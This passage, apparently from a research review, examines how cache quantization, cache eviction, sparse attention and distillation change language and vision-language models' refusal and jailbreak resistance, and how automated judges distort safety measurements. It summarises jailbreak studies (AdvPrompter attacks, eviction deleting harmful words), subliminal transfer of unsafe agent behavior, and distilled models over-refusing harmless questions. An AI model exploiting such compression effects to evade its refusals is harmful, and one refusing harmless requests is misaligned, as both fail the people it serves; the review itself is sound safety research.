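where R_c is a channel's range and R is the largest range in the layer. In the example, this is 1 − (1.6/30)² = 99.7%. If the refusal channel had a range of 27 instead, separate scales would remove only 19% of its error.

Xu and colleagues write that the directions responsible for safety are 100 to 1,000 times more vulnerable to rounding than the representation as a whole. They derive this factor by assuming that these directions carry between a hundredth and a thousandth of the average energy per dimension. The factor fits their interpretation of the results but isn't an independent measurement. The theory also explains how refusal could collapse while perplexity stays steady, but this pattern barely appears in the net refusal rates.

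### A diagnostic and two repairs

The repair experiments support the idea that shared scales matter, at least in some models. Xu and colleagues begin by rounding one layer's cache at a time and measuring how many refusals the model loses, using at least 50 prompts. They count the sensitive layers and pick out the worst one. In that layer, they compare a single shared scale with a separate scale for each channel. The result is a score they call per-channel reduction:

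PCR = 1 − (refusals lost with separate scales) / (refusals lost with a shared scale)

For example, rounding only Qwen-2.5-7B's first layer to 3 bits with a shared scale eliminated 68.8% of the model's refusals. Using separate scales restored about half of those refusals, for a PCR of 54.5%. In Gemma-2-9B, rounding the worst layer eliminated only 5.4% of refusals, and separate scales restored all of them, for a PCR of 100%.

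If the PCR is high and few layers are sensitive, the operator should use finer scales, each shared by 64 channels. If the PCR is low, the operator should keep the worst layers at 16 bits. If the PCR is intermediate, or if it is high and many layers are sensitive, the operator should do both. The procedure takes about 35 minutes on one GPU.

The two extreme cases fit this rule. In Qwen-2.5-7B at 4 bits, keeping the first two of 28 layers at 16 bits cut lost refusals from 90.3% to 1.9%, while finer scales only reduced them to 88.2%. In Gemma at 2 bits, finer scales cut lost refusals from 92.0% to 2.7%, while protecting the first two layers only reduced them to 79.2%. Protecting two layers chosen by an attention-based rule had almost no effect on lost refusals in either model.

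The score is less reliable between these extremes. KIVI, a published method that gives each key channel its own scale, avoided only 22% of DeepSeek-7B's losses at 2 bits, although the model's PCR of 87.5% implied that separate scales would help greatly. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has a PCR of 70%, finer scales increased the losses at 3 bits by nearly half. The repairs also don't always follow the stated rule. The rule calls for both measures in Yi-1.5-9B, which has a PCR of 50%, but the listed repair is finer scales alone. In Mistral, lost refusals fell from 15.2% to 7.3%, but the repair may mainly have reduced random label changes.

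Some repairs also use more memory than Xu and colleagues report. Their 7% overhead for Qwen is the share of layers kept at 16 bits. With two layers at 16 bits and 26 at 4, the cache averages 4.86 bits, which takes 21% more memory than a uniform 4-bit cache. They report a 47% overhead for Phi-3.5-mini, but keeping 15 of its 32 layers at 16 bits and the rest at 3 takes about three times the memory of a uniform 3-bit cache.

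### Deleting cache entries

Cache eviction raises a different problem, because it can remove parts of the harmful request. *AnchorKV* (Ni and Lao, 2026) tested FastKV on the text-only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. FastKV processes all tokens up to a chosen layer, then passes only those with the highest attention scores to the later layers. It therefore resembles pruning visual tokens inside a language model and can affect the first word of the reply.

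The jailbreaks came from AdvPrompter, a method that trains a language model to write fluent attack prompts. When Llama itself wrote the prompts, keeping 25% of the tokens raised the attack success rate from 0.440 to 0.506. When a Mistral model wrote them, the rate rose from 0.299 to 0.632. These are averages over ten random seeds, and the compressed and uncompressed results barely overlapped for the Mistral prompts.

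Ni and Lao propose that a jailbreak's elaborate framing draws attention away from the harmful words, so FastKV deletes them and leaves the later layers with too little evidence to trigger a refusal. Wang and colleagues, however, propose that the harmful tokens remain after visual token pruning and receive more attention.

RobustKV, a 2024 defense by Jiang and colleagues, uses the same observation to block attacks. As Ni and Lao describe it, RobustKV typically deletes the 20% of cache entries with the lowest attention scores at every attention head. Because a successful jailbreak has to direct attention to its framing, the deleted entries tend to include the harmful request, and the model can't answer a request missing from its cache. An attacker can word the prompt so that the request gets more attention, but then the framing gets less and is less likely to work.

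Deleting the harmful words therefore appears to weaken refusal with FastKV but block the attack with RobustKV. Both could be true if FastKV leaves enough of the request for the model to answer but too little to trigger a refusal, while RobustKV removes nearly all of it. Song and colleagues found a similar danger when text in images is only partly legible. Testing this explanation would require recording which words of each request remain and whether the reply answers the request.

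Ni and Lao's remedy, AnchorKV, also makes FastKV more likely to delete harmful words. They compute a "harm" direction from the key vectors at FastKV's selection layer, much as Arditi and colleagues computed a refusal direction. On new prompts, a random harmful prompt scored higher along this direction than a random harmless one 99.6% of the time. AnchorKV subtracts a penalty from the importance of tokens that lie along this direction, so FastKV keeps fewer of them. The penalty improved safety up to a point, but when it was too strong, the model lost too much of the prompt's content and the benefit reversed. This fits the idea that deleting harmful words can help or hurt safety depending on how many remain.

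Eviction can also change how a model words its refusals. In *When Keywords Drop but Classifiers Hold*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put about 2,000 tokens of harmless filler between the system instructions and each of 200 harmful requests. After the text-only model Qwen2.5-3B processed the whole prompt, the software deleted everything from the cache except the first four tokens and the last 30%.

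A search for refusal phrases found refusals in 98.0% of replies before eviction and 80.5% after. A classifier from HarmBench put the rate at 99.0% before and 99.5% after. People read the 56 replies that the two methods labeled differently and agreed with the classifier on 53. Most of these replies were polite redirections without a stock phrase such as "I cannot". Accuracy on 100 mathematics questions was 50% both before and after eviction.

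This result is reassuring only for the kind of eviction the researchers tested. The request came at the end of the prompt, so it stayed in the cache, and the model generated the crucial first token of its reply before any deletion. FastKV doesn't guarantee either of these conditions.

The results also varied with the setup. Without filler, the phrase count did not change, and the attention-based SnapKV left it at 98.0% even with filler. On 200 official HarmBench prompts, the classifier did find fewer refusals, 92.5% compared with 97.0%. In a 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B, the phrase count fell from 96% to 39% while the classifier stayed at 100%. That doesn't establish that the Llama model kept refusing, because HarmBench's classifier is designed to recognize harmful answers and would also count gibberish as a refusal.

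In reasoning models, cache eviction can lower the quality of harmful answers without making the model more willing to refuse. In *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested three text-only models with SnapKV and PyramidKV, limiting the cached prompt to 64 entries. GPT-4o rated the harm in replies to 50 jailbreaks on a six-point scale. For a distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama, SnapKV lowered the average rating from 2.92 to 0.78, a large apparent gain in safety.

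But refusals became less common under cache compression. The models started to comply but failed, often because the reply drifted off the task near the end. Their reasoning also got worse. The same Llama's score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell from 46.7% to 20.0%, although its score on the easier MATH-500 fell only from 88.0% to 85.0%. An operator who checked only the easier test might have approved this setting and concluded that it made the model safer.

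These studies delete different cache entries at different times and score the replies differently, so they don't give a single figure for the effect of eviction. Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested cache compression against a range of jailbreaks in four families of language models and likewise call its effect double-edged. FastKV's result is the most worrying, because the method deletes tokens before the reply begins and can delete the request.

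### Sparse attention

Developers of sparse attention, which skips some comparisons between tokens, judge it mainly by accuracy and speed. In *A Unified Sparse Attention via Multi-Granularity Compression*, Liu, Cao and He (2025) present UniSparse, which works on text and multimodal models without retraining. They report that it keeps at least 99% of full attention's accuracy and computes attention up to 2.61 times faster than FlashAttention.

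UniSparse averages neighboring queries and keys into "composite tokens". Averaging eight at a time cuts the number of comparisons by a factor of 64. UniSparse uses the rough attention weights from these comparisons to rank blocks of tokens, then computes ordinary attention for the top-ranked blocks and skips the rest.

Averaging over a block can hide a single important token. Suppose that for some query, one block of eight tokens has a score of 4 for one token and 0 for the other seven, while every token in another block of eight scores 1. Full attention gives the first block e⁴ + 7 = 61.6 and the second 8e = 21.7 before normalization, so the first gets 74% of the weight. After averaging, the blocks score 0.5 and 1, and the first gets only 38%. A method that kept only the higher-scoring block would drop the one with the most important token.

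Liu and colleagues found that this rarely disturbs the ranking on long-document tasks, where the rough and exact rankings had a correlation above 0.98. But a harmful request can be a few words in a long document or a small patch of text in an image, and an average correlation is weak evidence about such cases. There appears to be no published test of whether skipping blocks in this kind of sparse attention affects refusal or jailbreak resistance.

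Some developers build sparse attention into training instead, as DeepSeek does with Native Sparse Attention. If safety training also uses the sparse pattern, the model learns to refuse with the same attention it will use when deployed. Methods added after training, like UniSparse, lack this safeguard.

### Images in the cache

Researchers have extensively tested how cache compression affects the capabilities of vision-language models. *Mixing Importance with Diversity* (2025) evaluates a compression method on LLaVA-NeXT, InternVL3 and Qwen2-VL by having them read documents, charts and signs and write captions, and on Qwen2.5-VL by having it locate items on a screen. None of these tests measures refusal or is designed to detect invented objects. There seems to be no published experiment on how cache rounding or eviction changes refusal or jailbreak resistance in image or video models, and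 there is very little on hallucination.

The text-only results can't fill this gap, because images change what is in the cache. The photograph of the bottles under the sink takes up 768 tokens, in 24 rows of 32, and the question after it might take 30. The eviction rule that Chen and colleagues tested would keep the question and about 209 visual tokens, roughly the bottom quarter of the picture. The question's tokens would already contain some information from the rest of the picture, but a long description of the photograph would have to rely on what remained in the cache.

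A harmless image could also make the cache store a typed request less precisely. When a method gives each channel one scale for many tokens, as KIVI does for keys, extreme values in the visual tokens would make the rounding steps coarser for the text tokens that share the scale.

Some evidence suggests that a vision-language model's cache contains information that matters for safety and much less for other abilities. In *SPARK*, Azfar and Khan (2026) edited cached keys and values to defend against jailbreaks. They briefly trained a copy of the model to give harmful answers, recorded how its keys and values shifted on the same inputs, and removed the directions of those shifts from the original model's cache. A small trained component then restored useful information. In LLaVA-OneVision-7B, attack success on MM-SafetyBench fell from 39.2% to 12.4%, while the score on MMMU, a general test of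 multimodal knowledge, fell only from 48.4 to 47.8.

SPARK shows that a change to the cache can shift safety by 27 points while a capability score barely changes. But its edits deliberately target harmful behavior and don't compress anything, so rounding errors may not have a comparable effect. An equivalent test of compression would be easy to run, because the cache format is a setting in vLLM. An operator could serve one vision-language model with a 16-bit cache and with both FP8 formats, give it the same requests in text and in images each time, and count how many responses become safer and how many become less safe.

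## Training experiments: safety behavior in distilled models

The obvious baseline for a pruned or quantized model is the same model before compression. A distilled student is a different model from its teacher, and usually a smaller one, so the result of a safety test depends on which model the student is compared with.

Suppose a teacher model has an attack success rate of 5%, and a smaller model's rate rises from 12% to 27% after distillation. A copy of the small model fine-tuned on the same data without a teacher reaches 25%. The student's rate is 22 points higher than the teacher's, which matters to a company that replaces the teacher with the student to save money, but this gap mixes the effects of size, earlier safety training and distillation. The 15-point rise from the student's original rate is the effect of the whole training run. Only the 2-point difference between the student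 and the copy fine-tuned without a teacher isolates the teacher's contribution.

### Harmless data, weaker refusals

Budathoki and colleagues distilled three text-only students from larger models in the same families. They used about 11,400 ordinary instructions from Dolly, a public dataset, with no deliberately harmful requests. They also fine-tuned each student on the same data without a teacher. The table gives attack success when both kinds of training used the chat format, which marks the user's and the model's turns with special tokens.

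| Student | Benchmark | Before training | Fine-tuned, no teacher | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 28.7% | 30.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2% | 22.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6% | 13.3% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 41.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7% | 31.9% | 30.8% |

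Distillation raised attack success in all six comparisons, including by 27.6 points for Llama on HarmBench and 35.3 points for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. But fine-tuning without a teacher model raised it slightly more in three of the six, including Gemma on SORRY-Bench, where the increase was largest. Gemma's loss of refusals on that benchmark therefore comes mainly from fine-tuning on Dolly. Budathoki and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the effect is not specific to distillation.

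The best evidence for extra damage from the teacher is Llama's result on HarmBench, where distillation was 17 points worse than fine-tuning, but this result is unusually sensitive to the details of the experiment. With two other versions of the distillation loss, the student's attack success rate was about 26%, only 4 points above the fine-tuned copy. With the original loss, removing the tokens that mark the boundaries of the text and its turns from the test prompts lowered the rate from 39.8% to 25.8%. On Gemma, the two alternative losses gave 41% and 38% on SORRY-Bench, compared with 53% for fine-tuning, so some forms of distillation may do less harm than ordinary training.

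A few entries in the published comparison are evidently fractions labeled as percentages. Llama's attack success rate on AdvBench after fine-tuning without the chat format appears as 0.0096%, but even one success among AdvBench's 520 prompts would be 0.19%. Read as a fraction, 0.0096 is 5 successes out of 520, or 0.96%. With the same correction, several other near-zero rates for the fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models become 1.5% to 7%. In the chat format, the corrected rates are 1 to 2 percentage points below those for distillation. One Gemma result appears as 28.7% in two tables and 17.8% in another.

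The teachers may also have had little refusal behavior for their students to learn. The table of utility results lists them as fine-tuned, and the Gemma teacher's average score there is 31.5, compared with 22.9 for the unmodified 9-billion-parameter model. When Budathoki and colleagues fine-tuned that model in the chat format, its attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 12.1% to 46.4%. The Qwen teacher's attack success rate was 38.8%, higher than its student's before distillation.

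All three students would have passed an ordinary quality check, since their average ROUGE-L score, which is based on word overlap, rose by 6 to 9 points. This increase is weaker evidence of improved ability than it seems, because one of the four test sets comes from Dolly and a student can score higher by copying Dolly's style. On Vicuna, a set of 80 questions from another source, every student's score fell by 1 to 2 points.

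### The format of the training examples

Budathoki and colleagues also trained students with plain "Instruction" and "Response" headings instead of the chat format, then tested every student in the chat format. Distillation in the plain format weakened safety much less in most cases. On SORRY-Bench, it raised the success of attacks on Gemma by 3 points instead of 35.

They attribute the damage mainly to the student's format, based on runs where the teacher and student received the same examples in different formats.

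| Student's format | Teacher's format | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | – | 16.0% | 12.2% |
| Plain | Plain | 19.2% | 29.8% |
| Plain | Chat | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Chat | Plain | 18.3% | 13.4% |
| Chat | Chat | 51.4% | 39.8% |

Gemma suffered major damage only when both the teacher and the student used the chat format, so these results don't attribute the damage to the student's format alone. Switching the teacher from plain to chat format raised Gemma's rate by 33 points when the student was in chat format, and switching the student raised it by 34 points when the teacher was in chat format. Fine-tuning Gemma in chat format with no teacher gave a rate of 53.2%, so distilling from a teacher in plain format seems to have prevented most of the damage. One possible reason is that a teacher fine-tuned on chat-formatted examples behaves more like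 the original model when the chat tokens are missing, but the experiments don't test this.

Budathoki and colleagues suggest training in plain format and deploying in chat format, but the protection depends on the deployment format. When they tested Gemma in plain format, the plain-trained student complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench requests, compared with 19.9% for the original model. Training may have weakened refusal mostly in the format used for training. The operator of a hosted service controls the format, but anyone who downloads the weights can change it.

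Mixing the formats is a less drastic option. With half the examples in each format, Gemma kept nearly all of its gain in ROUGE-L, scoring 29.6 compared with 30.2 for chat format alone. Attacks on SORRY-Bench succeeded 38.9% of the time, down from 51.4% with chat format alone but still more than twice the original rate.

The students' refusal direction changed more with chat-format distillation, which fits the overall pattern. Its cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.53 to 0.75, compared with at least 0.97 after plain-format distillation. But a developer couldn't rely on this measure to detect weakened safety. The Llama student distilled in plain format had a similarity of 0.97 and separated harmful from harmless prompts along its refusal direction as well as the original did, yet the attack success rate on HarmBench had more than doubled.

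### Training on a teacher's refusals

If harmless data weaken refusal, training the student on refusals might help. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with three text-only students in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*. They trained the students on replies from OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages. They then tested the students on MultiJail, which has 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages, including some languages absent from the training data. Attacks on the teacher succeeded 3.1% of the time.

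| Student | Training replies | Attack success | Accuracy on GSM8K mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 12.5% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | All | 13.9% | 62.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | Simple refusals only | 5.9% | 61.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | None | 5.0% | 60.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B | All | 21.6% | 53.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | Simple refusals only | 12.0% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 5.7% | 92.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 8.3% | 87.5% |
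| Qwen3-8B | Simple refusals only | 4.0% | 87.7% |

Training on all the replies made Gemma and Qwen clearly less safe, with similar results across five training runs of each. Llama's increase in harmful replies was not statistically significant (p ≈ 0.73), and in three of its four runs the rate was slightly below the original 12.5%. The share of safe replies still fell by about 6 points in those three runs, because more replies were irrelevant or incoherent. The claim that all three students became easier to jailbreak is therefore too strong.

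Zhang and colleagues suspected that some of o1-mini's replies were poor examples for Gemma to imitate. When asked whether Hitler had any good ideas, for instance, o1-mini discussed policies that some people credit to him and explained why they can't be separated from his crimes. The trained Gemma began with a condemnation but then listed ideas that had appealed to Germans. A judge model classified 33% of o1-mini's replies as such "boundary" cases, 57% as simple refusals and 10% as neither.

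Training only on the simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than before distillation and more than halved Gemma's increase. This supports the suspicion about boundary replies but doesn't establish it, because the filtered dataset also left out the 10% labeled "neither", a category that includes replies that comply with the harmful request. The filtered dataset was also 43% smaller, and the experiment had no control trained on a random subset of the same size. A student trained only on simple refusals may also refuse harmless questions, but the experiment did not measure this.

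Every trained student in the table lost at least 4 points on GSM8K, so an accuracy check would have flagged them all, but it wouldn't have shown which became safer and which became less safe. Llama lost about 8 points of accuracy when trained on all the replies and 9 when trained on simple refusals, but its attack success was more than twice as high when trained on all the replies.

Distillation can also increase harmful replies by making a model better at answering in a language but not at refusing. In Swahili and Javanese, which were not in the training data, Qwen's rate of irrelevant or incoherent replies fell by about 10 points after distillation, and its rate of harmful replies rose by a similar amount. Larger students did no better overall, with attack success rising by 8.4 points in a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, 6.8 points in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and 0.9 points in a 14-billion-parameter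 Qwen3.

The experiment had no control that trained the student models on safe replies from another source, such as their own refusals, so it can't distinguish the effect of learning from o1-mini from the general effect of fine-tuning. Earlier fine-tuning research found that models trained on their own replies lost little safety, so this control could give a very different result.

### Imitating words or probabilities

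OpenAI does not release o1-mini's full output probabilities, so the students could learn only from its text. Logit-based distillation might preserve refusal better because it uses the teacher's probabilities, which are computed from raw scores called logits.

According to Zhang and colleagues, *To Distill or Not to Distill*, an anonymous submission to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, found that every distillation method it tested could weaken safety. Logit-based methods did 50% more damage than learning from text alone. The submission links the damage to greater uncertainty about individual words and to drift in the meaning of replies.

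The results from Budathoki and colleagues only partly support this finding. Their distillation also used the teacher's probabilities, and it did much more damage than fine-tuning on text in one of six comparisons, somewhat more in two and slightly less in three. However, their text came from the dataset rather than the teacher, so the two methods differed in the source of the training signal as well as its kind.

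### Changes that ordinary tests miss

Teacher models can pass unwanted behavior to their students even when the training data look clean. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) tested this with text-only agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The students learned from filtered records of an unsafe teacher's work. Unsafe behavior rose by 34.3 points in one setting. In a more realistic setting, it was 20.0 points higher than in a control trained on data in the same format, although results varied widely between training runs.

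The student averaged 73.7% on three capability tests, the same as the baseline. It lost 2.7 points on general knowledge but gained 2.8 on mathematics, so a developer who checked only the average would have seen no sign of a problem. This is a clear case of differential degradation, but it was caused by an unsafe teacher rather than by making the model smaller.

Distilled reasoning models show more mixed changes. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared them with ordinary instruction-tuned models. When examples in the prompt encouraged models to reveal personal data, the distilled models leaked it in 50% of cases, compared with 97% for the baselines. But they endorsed stereotypes more often (10.5% against 4.9%) and refused more harmless moral questions (32% against 0.5%). They also resisted only 20% of attacks from the HADES jailbreak benchmark, compared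 with 80% for the baselines.

These differences can't be attributed to distillation alone. One student, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, has Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as its baseline, but DeepSeek built the student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a mathematics model. The baseline therefore had instruction and safety training that the student's starting model may not have had. The comparison can still help someone choose between the two models, but it doesn't show how much refusal behavior the distillation removed.

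### Correcting the student's own replies

Distillation can also make a student safer when researchers design it for that purpose. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used SafeLM-1.7B as the teacher. Its developers had built safety into pretraining by rewriting risky web text as safer explanations, refusals and educational articles. The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, the teacher's ordinary counterpart of the same size.

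The method is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes a reply and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next word. In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes the replies. If a student sometimes starts with "Sure, here is" but the teacher never does, only on-policy training shows the student how to recover from that opening, because the teacher evaluates the words that follow it. In one example from early in training, the student was asked for tools to collect email addresses from websites. It apologized, then described some tools anyway. Later it refused without naming any.

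The two methods also used different losses. Off-policy training minimized the standard (forward) divergence Σ p log(p/q), where p is the teacher's distribution and q is the student's. On-policy training minimized the reverse divergence Σ q log(q/p), which swaps p and q. If the student gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.9 and "Sure" 0.1, while the teacher gives them 0.999 and 0.001, the forward divergence is 0.10 and the reverse divergence is 0.37. The reverse divergence therefore penalizes the student more for giving probability to a word that is very unlikely under the teacher.

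Shang and colleagues fine-tuned each model on GSM8K, as a customer might to adapt it to mathematics, and measured attack success on four text benchmarks before and after.

| Training | Attack success before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training without a teacher | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| On-policy, ordinary safety-trained teacher | 1.8% | 15.8% | 48.1% |
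| Off-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| On-policy, SafeLM teacher | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |
| SafeLM itself, after safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |

The controls make this stronger evidence than a comparison of the student before and after distillation. Only SafeLM combined with on-policy training gave lasting protection, so neither the extra training nor the teacher was enough alone. The off-policy run also used a different loss, so some of the benefit may come from the reverse divergence rather than from on-policy training. A safety test immediately after distillation would have shown almost none of the difference, since all the students began with attack success below 3%.

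The protection was weaker in students from another model family. After the same fine-tuning, attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time against a distilled Llama-3.2-3B and 18.7% of the time against one with ordinary safety training. For Llama-3-8B, the rates were 11.9% and 16.7%. When at least a fifth of the fine-tuning data were harmful, the distilled SmolLM2 had no advantage over the one with ordinary safety training.

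*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) needs no separate teacher. It adds the refusal direction to a model's activations, which makes the model refuse almost everything, and uses this altered copy as the teacher. To keep the student from learning to refuse everything too, it applies the distillation loss to only 50 tokens associated with refusal, and trains on 100 harmful requests.

In Qwen2.5-7B, average attack success on seven benchmarks fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, while the average capability score barely changed (68.9 before, 69.2 after). Attack success fell less in Llama-3.2-3B, from 5.3% to 4.1%, and hardly at all in Llama-3-8B, from 3.8% to 3.5%. A model that refused every request would score poorly on the capability tests, but these tests don't measure over-refusal, which could have increased.

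The method's effect on safety depended heavily on the choice of tokens. When Li and colleagues chose them using replies from the unaltered Llama-3-8B, the list consisted mostly of formatting tokens such as line breaks, and training with it raised attack success on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%. A small change in what the student imitates can therefore cause a safety method to remove refusals.

SafeLM is no larger than its students, and SafeSteer leaves the model's size unchanged, so both methods are safety training rather than compression. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) is closer to the practical problem of running small models with little memory and computation. It trains a soft prompt, a short series of vectors placed in the model's input, to reproduce the safety behavior of a text-only model paired with a separate guard model. This improved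 safety with less than 1% more memory and less than 10% more computation. A developer could add such a prompt to a small model whose refusals are weak.

### Distilled vision-language models

Shang and colleagues also tested on-policy distillation on a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They started from a version fine-tuned on VLGuard, a safety dataset with images, and used the text-only SafeLM as the teacher. The image encoder stayed fixed. They then fine-tuned the model on ScienceQA to see whether its safety would last.

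| Version | Attack success before ScienceQA training | After | Accuracy on TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.0% | 46.8% | 75.5% |
| VLGuard training | 0.0% | 33.3% | 64.6% |
| VLGuard training and distillation | 0.0% | 8.8% | 74.5% |

The distilled model kept far more of its safety and avoided the 11-point loss on TextVQA, a test of reading text in images. This is good evidence that a text-only teacher can help a vision-language student refuse harmful requests that come with images. However, the distilled version also trained on general visual instructions from the LLaVA-1.5 dataset, which the VLGuard version apparently did not. Those examples could explain the better TextVQA score and some of the retained safety. Training a version with the same extra data but no teacher would show how much the teacher contributed. The harmful prompts came from VLGuard, so the result may not hold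 for attacks that look different, such as requests written inside an image.

The experiment doesn't measure how distilling a large vision-language model into a smaller one affects safety. The text-only studies suggest that distillation could weaken or strengthen refusal depending on the data, the format and the teacher, but they don't show how large the change would be. A direct test would compare the student with the larger teacher, with itself before distillation, and with a copy trained on the same images and answers without a teacher. Outside researchers can run this test only if the developer releases the student's pre-distillation weights, because the public version of a model such as Qwen3-VL is already distilled.

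The evidence on hallucination is even less direct. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) found that text-only student models trained on one sampled reply per prompt underestimated how much their teachers' answers varied, and so became overconfident. If the same happens with images, a student could state a doubtful detail as confidently as a clear one.

Distillation could also teach a student to describe things it can't see. Suppose the teacher processes the photograph of the cupboard in enough detail to read "bleach" on a small label, while the student receives too few visual tokens to read it. The training loss still rewards the student for saying "bleach", so it may learn to guess from the shape of the bottle. A test for this would include photographs in which similar bottles contain something else.

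## Measurement studies: can safety scores be compared across builds?

Nearly every safety score in these studies comes from an automated judge. Two builds can still be compared despite many judging mistakes if the mistakes are equally common in both. But compression changes how a model words its replies, so a judge may score one build's replies less accurately than the other's. The extra mistakes then look like an effect of compression on safety.

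### How a judge's error becomes an effect

Abbas, Zia and Windridge express this as an equation in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*. Let π be the true refusal rate. The detector's sensitivity s is the share of real refusals that it recognizes, and its specificity c is the share of other replies that it correctly leaves unflagged. The measured refusal rate is

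m = sπ + (1 − c)(1 − π)

With f for the full-precision model and q for the quantized build, the measured change is

m_q − m_f = (s_f + c_f − 1)(π_q − π_f) + (s_q − s_f) π_q − (c_q − c_f)(1 − π_q)

The first term is the true change, reduced by the detector's errors. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, a real 10-point drop is measured as 7 points. The other two terms are zero if the detector has the same sensitivity and specificity on both builds. Otherwise, they can produce an apparent change where there is none or reverse the direction of a real one.

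Suppose a model and its quantized build both actually refuse 80% of harmful requests, and the refusal detector has no false positives. It catches 95% of the original's refusals but only 85% of the quantized build's, which are phrased less predictably. Measured refusal then falls from 0.95 × 80% = 76% to 0.85 × 80% = 68%, a drop of 8 points with no change in behavior. The results of the phrase search and the classifier that Chen and colleagues used under cache eviction diverged in a similar way.

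The error can also hide a real drop in refusals. Suppose the true refusal rate falls from 80% to 70% and sensitivity stays at 95%, but specificity falls from 100% to 70% because the build's harmful answers often contain a word on the refusal list. The measured rate then falls only from 76% to 75.5%.

### Phrase searches against human labels

To estimate the size of this problem, Abbas and colleagues tested eight text-only models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, each at 16-, 8- and 4-bit precision. Their first detector searched the first 200 characters of each reply for 30 refusal phrases. Two people then labeled 100 replies without knowing which model or precision had produced them.

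On the 90 labeled replies to harmful requests, the detector found 15 of the 45 refusals, a recall of 33%. It missed refusals that used "can't" with a curly apostrophe and refusals that came after a long preamble. The 33% figure makes these misses look more common than they are, because the researchers deliberately included 20 replies with these features. Without those 20, recall was 60%. Across all the replies, the detector flagged 91% as many refusals as a corrected version that handles both cases.

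The human labels are themselves uncertain. When annotators judged whether a reply was a refusal, their Cohen's kappa was 0.43. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and a score of 1 means perfect agreement. Two people who each called half of the replies refusals would score about 0.43 if they agreed on 71% of all replies. The researchers used the annotators' labels after adjudication.

Abbas and colleagues then used the human labels to correct the automated counts. They sorted all 12,480 replies to harmful requests into four groups, according to whether the corrected detector found a refusal and whether Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, found harm. They used the labels to calculate the share of harmful replies in each group. If that share is 60% in one group, and the group grows from 20% to 25% of all replies after quantization, its contribution to the estimated rate of harmful replies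 rises by 3 percentage points. The table compares the results with those of WildGuard, a larger safety classifier.

| Measure | 16-bit | 4-bit | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, corrected phrase search | 58.0% | 53.3% | −4.7 |
| Refusal, WildGuard | 59.2% | 55.0% | −4.2 |
| Refusal, corrected with human labels | 63.6% | 60.0% | −3.6 |
| Harmful compliance, corrected with human labels | 28.0% | 30.6% | +2.6 |

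By this estimate, 2.6 of the 4.7 points of lost refusals became harmful answers. Another 1.0 became replies that neither refused nor helped with the harmful request, and 1.1 were still refusals that the detector missed. Counting every lost refusal as a harmful answer would overstate the increase in harmful answers by about 80%.

The 2.6-point estimate has a narrow 95% interval, from 1.7 to 3.5, but only because the method assumes that the share of harmful replies within each group is the same at every precision. That assumption nearly rules out the problem that the equation describes. If the share were 2.6 points lower at 4 bits in every group, the rise would disappear. The labels are not precise enough to test this, since the difference estimated from them could be anywhere between −23 and +31 points. The direction of the effect is better supported, because WildGuard and the corrected detector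 gave the same direction in all eight models.

The average also combines very different models. The refusal rate of the 4-bit SmolLM2-1.7B fell by 18.5 points, as measured by the corrected detector. Three other models refused fewer than 15% of harmful requests to begin with, so their rates could not fall as far.

### Accuracy scores depend on the method too

Testing for differential degradation requires reliable scores for both capability and safety. Even multiple-choice tests, which look objective, have two common scoring methods. Cloze scoring computes the probability the model assigns to each answer as a continuation of the question. In lettered scoring, the prompt lists all the answers and the model picks A, B or C.

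These methods gave opposite results for the 4-bit SmolLM2-1.7B on HaluEval, which asks a model to choose between a correct answer and a hallucinated one. Accuracy rose by 9.8 points with cloze scoring based on the average probability per token, and by 0.8 points with cloze scoring based on the total probability of the answer. With lettered scoring, it fell by 13.6 points, or by 7.3 when the researchers averaged over both orders of the answers. Across 64 comparisons, the changes measured by cloze and lettered scoring had a correlation of only 0.10, though it could have been about 0.77 even with random noise.

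This is partly because small models often choose answers by position. SmolLM2-135M scored 97.5% on HaluEval when the correct answer came first and 0.5% when it came second. Quantizing to 4 bits made five of the eight models pick the first answer more often and three less often. On a multiple-choice test, that change can look like a gain or loss of knowledge.

Yes/no questions have a similar weakness. On one such test, the 4-bit SmolLM2-135M's calibration error rose by 15 points, but the main change was that the model answered "yes" less often (19% of the time, down from 58%). After correction for that shift, its calibration error was 3 points lower than the original model's. POPE also uses yes/no questions, so its scores could mislead in the same way.

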